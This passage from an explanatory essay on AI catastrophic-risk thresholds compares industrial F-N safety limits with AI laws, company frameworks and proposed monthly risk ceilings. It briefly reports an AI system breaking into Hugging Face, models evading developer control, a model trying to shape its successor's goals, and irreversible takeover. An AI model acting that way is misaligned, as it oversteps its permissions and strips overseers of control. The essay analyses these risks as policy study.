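Bradley Monton takes the opposite view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommending that people treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argues that they will otherwise accept one long shot after another and needlessly end up poor and close to death. Most people do dismiss the mugger's offer as too improbable, but it is hard to turn that response into a rule, because any outcome becomes improbable if you describe it in enough detail. Ten more years of happy life could unfold in countless ways, and if each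 is too unlikely to count, you would have to ignore all of them.

### Every way out has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why no answer is comfortable. Imagine you are dying and have a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for ten years that works with probability 99.9%, which seems a good trade. He then offers 100 years with a probability of about 99.8%, and keeps multiplying the years by ten while cutting the probability by a thousandth of its current value. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is for $10^{50,000}$ years but has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working, so you almost certainly die that night.

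If each trade was an improvement, the final ticket should be better than the first. This view is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. If you should have stopped trading somewhere, then no increase in the prize at that point, however large, could make up for a tiny drop in probability. They call this timidity. You can avoid both only by denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

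Risk aversion in Buchak's sense doesn't solve the problem. With $R(p)=p^2$, a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion, so the devil only has to offer a prize a million times larger. Avoiding recklessness requires an upper limit on value or a rule for ignoring extreme outcomes, and both are forms of timidity.

Beckstead and Thomas find timidity implausible for many goods. Suppose you have a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone offers to save ten times as many in 99% of the cases where you would have succeeded, and one fewer in the other 1%. After 1,000 such offers, you have a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and a 0.1% chance of saving nobody instead of 1,000. A timid theory can rank this below the original 10% chance, even though each offer looks like a clear improvement. They don't claim that recklessness is any better, since it makes even the smallest chance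 of an infinite reward outweigh every finite reward.

### Are the probabilities for AI tiny?

The chance that the mugger would keep the promise was 1 in 10 quadrillion. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction by AI is about 1 in 260, and the AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 33. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100, and few people would call wearing a seatbelt fanatical. Estimates between 1% and 10% may be badly wrong, but they are too large for the objection from fanaticism to apply.

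Much lower estimates might be small enough to ignore. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, which would rule out the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million. But such a threshold has to apply to the whole risk. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is only about 1 in 20,000 a year. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each year separately would ignore the danger every year, even though the total risk is well above the threshold.

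A policy can address a large risk but barely change it. Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the winner would adopt a pause that lowers extinction risk by 2 percentage points. The vote has a 1 in 500 million chance of preventing extinction, which saves about 16 lives in expectation among people alive today. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests judging a small precaution, such as wearing a seatbelt on a single trip, as part of a general commitment that reduces a much larger total risk. The same reasoning applies to voting, because the voters together could lower the risk by 2 points.

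A large expected benefit doesn't justify every long shot. Pettigrew describes a donation that lowers extinction risk by one in a million billion. If extinction would eliminate 9 billion billion years of life, the donation saves 9,000 years in expectation, compared with 630 for a donation that has a 90% chance of saving ten children from malaria. Even if everyone on Earth made the first donation and the effects added up, extinction risk would fall by only about 1 in 120,000. The case for the first donation depends almost entirely on the huge number of future lives, so the worry about fanaticism (letting tiny chances of enormous outcomes dominate decisions) is serious here.

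Counting only people alive today removes that worry, because it caps the stakes at about 8.2 billion lives. A less than 1 in 8.2 billion chance of preventing extinction is then worth less than saving one life.

A government considering a pause is in a different position from a single donor. If the pause would lower extinction risk by 2 percentage points, it has a 1 in 50 chance of preventing extinction and saves 164 million expected lives, without giving extra weight to future people or rare disasters. That is more than the number of lives a one-year delay would lose, even if AI could have prevented every death that year. If the pause would lower the risk by only one in a million, it saves 8,200 expected lives, far fewer than the 1.1 million that a year's delay might lose to three diseases alone. Supporters of that pause would have to rely on the value of a very long future and answer the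 Pascal's mugging objection.

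## How do laws and safety rules set limits across levels of severity?

Regulators of chemical plants and other industries where one accident can kill many people had to decide how much extra weight to give large accidents long before the question came up for AI. Some expressed their decision as a limit on the exceedance curve. AI laws and company policies mostly name a level of harm without setting a maximum probability for it.

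### Limits on the whole curve

An F-N criterion is the highest yearly frequency $F$ that a regulator will accept for accidents that kill $N$ or more people. A plant's own F-N curve is in effect an exceedance curve, and it must stay below the criterion.

A Dutch decree on sites that handle dangerous substances, Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), told authorities to compare each site with three figures: $10^{-5}$ a year for accidents with at least 10 deaths, $10^{-7}$ for at least 100, and $10^{-9}$ for at least 1,000. All three lie on the line

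$$F(N) = \frac{10^{-3}}{N^2}.$$

On logarithmic axes this line has a slope of −2, so an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times rarer. If the rule treated every death alike, the accident would only have to be ten times rarer, which would keep $N \times F$ constant. At the Dutch limit, ten-death accidents would cause one expected death in 10,000 years and thousand-death accidents one in a million years, so the rule in effect gives each death in the larger accident a hundred times as much weight.

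*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, proposes a limit at one level of severity instead of a range of limits across levels. It would treat the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a cluster of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

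To apply that point to other death tolls, you have to choose a slope. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors, used −1, which adds no extra aversion to large accidents. It noted that recent research had questioned such aversion, and it favoured judging sites by expected deaths.

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch guide value, per year | British point extended with a slope of −1, per year |
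|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The British and Dutch figures differ 500-fold at 50 deaths and 10,000-fold at 1,000, partly because they serve different purposes. Risks above the British figure are intolerable, and operators below it must still reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The withdrawn guidance mentions a suggested factor of up to ten, so if a life is valued at £1.65 million, an operator close to the limit might have to spend £16.5 million to save one expected life. The Dutch figures were a guide value, which an authority could exceed if it gave reasons. The strict Dutch limit applied to individuals, and no home could stand where the yearly chance of dying in such an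 accident was above one in a million.

The Dutch have since given up the national guide value. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a memo for local officials, explains that an evaluation found the F-N curve hard for politicians and citizens to relate to. Since January 2024, the law has instead used "attention areas", which are zones where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Authorities must still consider the risk to groups inside these zones, but they now start from what an accident could do and where, rather than from a curve. The law kept the limit on risk to individuals. At least one province, Zuid-Holland, wrote the old guide value into its own policy (*Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*).

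### Holding AI to the same limits

HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Applying it to AI is therefore a thought experiment, but it shows a problem that any AI limit will face.

LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Spread evenly, that is about 4% a year, or 200 times the British limit. But the limit applies to one site, while the forecast covers every AI system in the world. Two hundred chemical sites that each just met the limit would also have a combined risk of about 4% a year. A cap on each company's risk can likewise leave the public facing a large total risk. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) notes that discussions of AI risk management tend to look at one company at a time, while society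 accepts the risk from all of them together.

Extending the lines to extinction gives absurd results. For 8.2 billion deaths, the British line allows a frequency of about 1 in 820 billion a year, and the Dutch line allows one almost a hundred billion times lower. Nobody could show that any technology meets either limit, and the extinction risk from asteroids and other known threats is probably far above both.

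Limits on individual risk are easier to apply to extinction, because each person's loss is the same as in any other fatal accident. HSE suggests a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", and regards 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI is about 1 in 20,000 a year, between the two. If catastrophes that leave survivors are included, and kill two billion people on average, each person's risk rises to about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is equal to the ceiling. The AI experts' figures from the same tournament imply a risk of about 1 in 1,500 a year, well above the ceiling.

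So even the less worried group puts the danger in the range where HSE would demand every reasonably practicable precaution. But HSE also warns that numerical estimates can mislead when used by themselves, and it holds that society regards some hazards as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme.

### AI laws name a severity but no probability

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's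 or user's control.

California's SB 53 uses almost the same threshold of 50 as HSE, but HSE also specifies a probability, 1 in 5,000 a year, while SB 53 requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The SB 53 definition also doesn't distinguish between larger harms, so an accident that kills 51 people and the extinction of humanity both qualify. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage such risks, including the thresholds they have chosen for themselves, but it doesn't forbid companies to run them.

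The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and banned releasing models that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Later amendments modeled the act on California's law, including its threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to say in advance which risks they will accept. For each major danger, they must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and leave a safety margin. Companies define the tiers mainly by what a model can do, although they may add estimates of risk. The code sets no maximum probability of harm, so two companies can comply while accepting very different risks.

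Companies' own policies focus on larger harms. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covered severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. According to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), OpenAI has since rewritten its safety rules and added stronger monitoring and security after its AI broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, gave an example of catastrophe on much the same scale. Later versions set thresholds by capability, such as whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses capabilities, such as whether a model could help attackers enough to add expected harm at a "severe" scale. Expected harm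 includes probability, but the framework doesn't specify how much expected harm is too much.

AI companies' safety frameworks are typically vague about how much risk the company would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% for defining this, because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Two companies could publish the same sentence even if one would accept a 1 in 100 chance of a severe disaster and the other only 1 in a million.

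Leaving out the number is sometimes reasonable. HSE also controls most hazards by requiring good practice, such as a guard on a dangerous machine, instead of setting a number. That works when engineers know from long experience which precautions are enough. For AI that escapes human control, the same evaluation found that companies' precautions remain "vastly underdeveloped" and that the companies typically describe open research directions instead.

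### From capability thresholds to a monthly ceiling

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, proposed stating directly how much risk is too much. For example, a rule might forbid an AI system from raising the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a given number of percentage points. They considered such risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended setting risk thresholds first, using them to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then relying mainly on the resulting capability thresholds to make decisions.

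The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) collected 166 experts' views on 98 statements in late 2024. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different purposes need different types of threshold, but it remained unclear which thresholds would be right. The Oxford initiative argued for quantitative risk tiers, each with its own required precautions, partly because a shared scale would make it easier to compare risks with benefits.

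In 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested, as an example, that the government could require each company to keep existential risk below 1% per month. The figure comes from estimates, later used by Gan, that going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months and that regulation could lower this to about 40% without letting China overtake the US. Spread over 18 months and three companies, 40% comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

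A monthly limit sounds small, but it adds up. A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 18 months would have a chance of causing catastrophe of

$$1 - 0.99^{18} \approx 16.5\%.$$

| Time at the ceiling | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11% | 30% |
| 18 months | 16.5% | 42% |
| 30 months | 26% | 60% |

The 18-month row matches the target of 40%. But regulation is supposed to slow development, and a year's delay would extend the 18 months to 30. Three companies at the ceiling would then run a 60% risk, not far below the 75% at full speed. To keep the total at 40% over 30 months, the average risk would have to be about 0.57% per company per month. Adding companies would also raise the total unless each had a lower limit. Capping the total risk for the whole period and dividing it among the companies would avoid both problems.

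The proposal itself calls its 1% ceiling "enormously high". It says US aviation rules allow at most a 1 in 1 billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, wants companies to prove that their yearly risk of losing control is below 1 in 100 million, which he says is in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. A company at the proposal's ceiling would exceed Russell's limit by a factor of about 11 million.

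Russell's figure is the risk that would be acceptable for a technology that people can refuse until it is safe. The AI Futures Project's figure is what one country could achieve while a rival keeps going, and it would change with the rival's behavior. The US could tighten its limit if China adopted similar rules, or relax it if China sped up. Someone who thinks a halt is feasible has no reason to settle for 1% a month.

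The AI Futures Project would ideally set limits at several levels of harm, from catastrophe up to extinction, much like an F-N criterion. Regulators would have to set the limits for smaller disasters separately, and far lower than a line with a slope of −1 drawn from the extinction limit. If that limit were 1% a month, the line would allow a 10% monthly chance of losing a tenth of humanity, and one disaster every month that kills 82 million people.

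### Who would measure the probability?

Under this proposal, the government would appoint several outside organizations to assess each company. Their staff would have the same access as employees and would estimate the risk over a coming period, because an assessment after a disaster would be useless. A weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company, would determine whether a company met the limit. METR already does similar assessments from inside AI companies, but its risk report gives no probabilities.

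Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) gives the government a larger role. The government would set binding standards on a fixed cycle, carry out the main checks itself, and accredit and supervise private verifiers. In the final phase, each area of risk would have one verifier. This makes it clear who is responsible, but because the probabilities are so disputed, the choice of verifier could decide the result.

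Averaging the estimates doesn't remove that difficulty. Suppose the monthly risk limit is 1%, and three equally weighted assessors put a company's risk at 0.01%, 0.5% and 5%. The company fails if the mean (1.8%) is used but passes if the median (0.5%) is used. With the mean, an assessor who says 5% can fail the company with any weight above a fifth, even if all the others say zero. A spread like this is realistic, since the skeptical and concerned groups in the 2023 experiment still gave probabilities more than 150 times apart after eight weeks of argument.

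The assessors would also need to agree on what they are estimating. The AI Futures Project admits it's hard to say when a takeover has become irreversible. A late sign, such as a billion deaths, might come long after governments had lost the power to act. An early sign, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's own data center, is more useful but harder to agree on, and might not always lead to catastrophe.

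### For and against limits that nobody can yet measure

Supporters of a risk ceiling want to give companies a reason to choose safer methods, not just slower ones, which a limit on computing power does not do. Under a risk ceiling, a company that used safer but ten times less efficient algorithms would lower its assessed risk and could keep working. A company that caught its model trying to shape the goals of the next model would have to withdraw the current model and fix the problem. The AI Futures Project adds that limiting research to a fixed share of computing power gains most of the extra time while AI is still fairly weak, but extra time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research.

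A stated limit also gives the public a figure to dispute, which a word like "severe" doesn't.

Nobody can check a 1% monthly risk of extinction against experience, but rejecting it for that reason would mean rejecting the Dutch figures too. No one will observe an accident that happens once in a billion years at one site. Engineers calculate its probability from things they know more about, such as how often a tank leaks and how far a gas cloud spreads. The Dutch rules also prescribed the software, the failure scenarios and the way to model the surrounding population, so that two analysts examining the same plant should get similar answers. AI assessors have no such agreed method and little data from which to calculate the risk. Until they have both, a company that fails the limit can fairly complain that other assessors would have passed it.

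Companies would also press the assessors to find their systems safe, and a government could use such a subjective test to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project raises both dangers itself, and warns that a badly run ceiling could displace rules that are harder to manipulate. A monthly ceiling might also do little to encourage research whose benefits come only years later, or to discourage work that rivals could steal.

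Other rules rely on things an inspector can measure. The same proposal suggests that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. Inspectors would not have to judge what counts as safety research, because a company that used the 25% to improve its models would be giving the results to its competitors. Another option is to let companies use models to help with AI research only if the models are at least nine months old. Gan notes that such a rule fixes the pace and lets the risk vary, while a ceiling does the opposite.

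Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favors a trigger under which governments would specify in advance when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and would press companies to change course only after they crossed that threshold. This avoids a monthly estimate, but someone still has to decide what "likely" and "severe" mean when setting the threshold.

The AI Futures Project would start with the simpler rules and move to a risk ceiling only after assessors had practiced, which seems like the right order. For several years, assessors could publish monthly risk estimates for three levels of harm (50 deaths, a million deaths and extinction) with no penalties attached. Regulators could then see whether independent teams examining the same company produce estimates within a factor of ten of one another. If AI becomes dangerous before assessors have had this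 practice, governments will have to rely on limits they can already enforce, even though those limits control the risk only indirectly.
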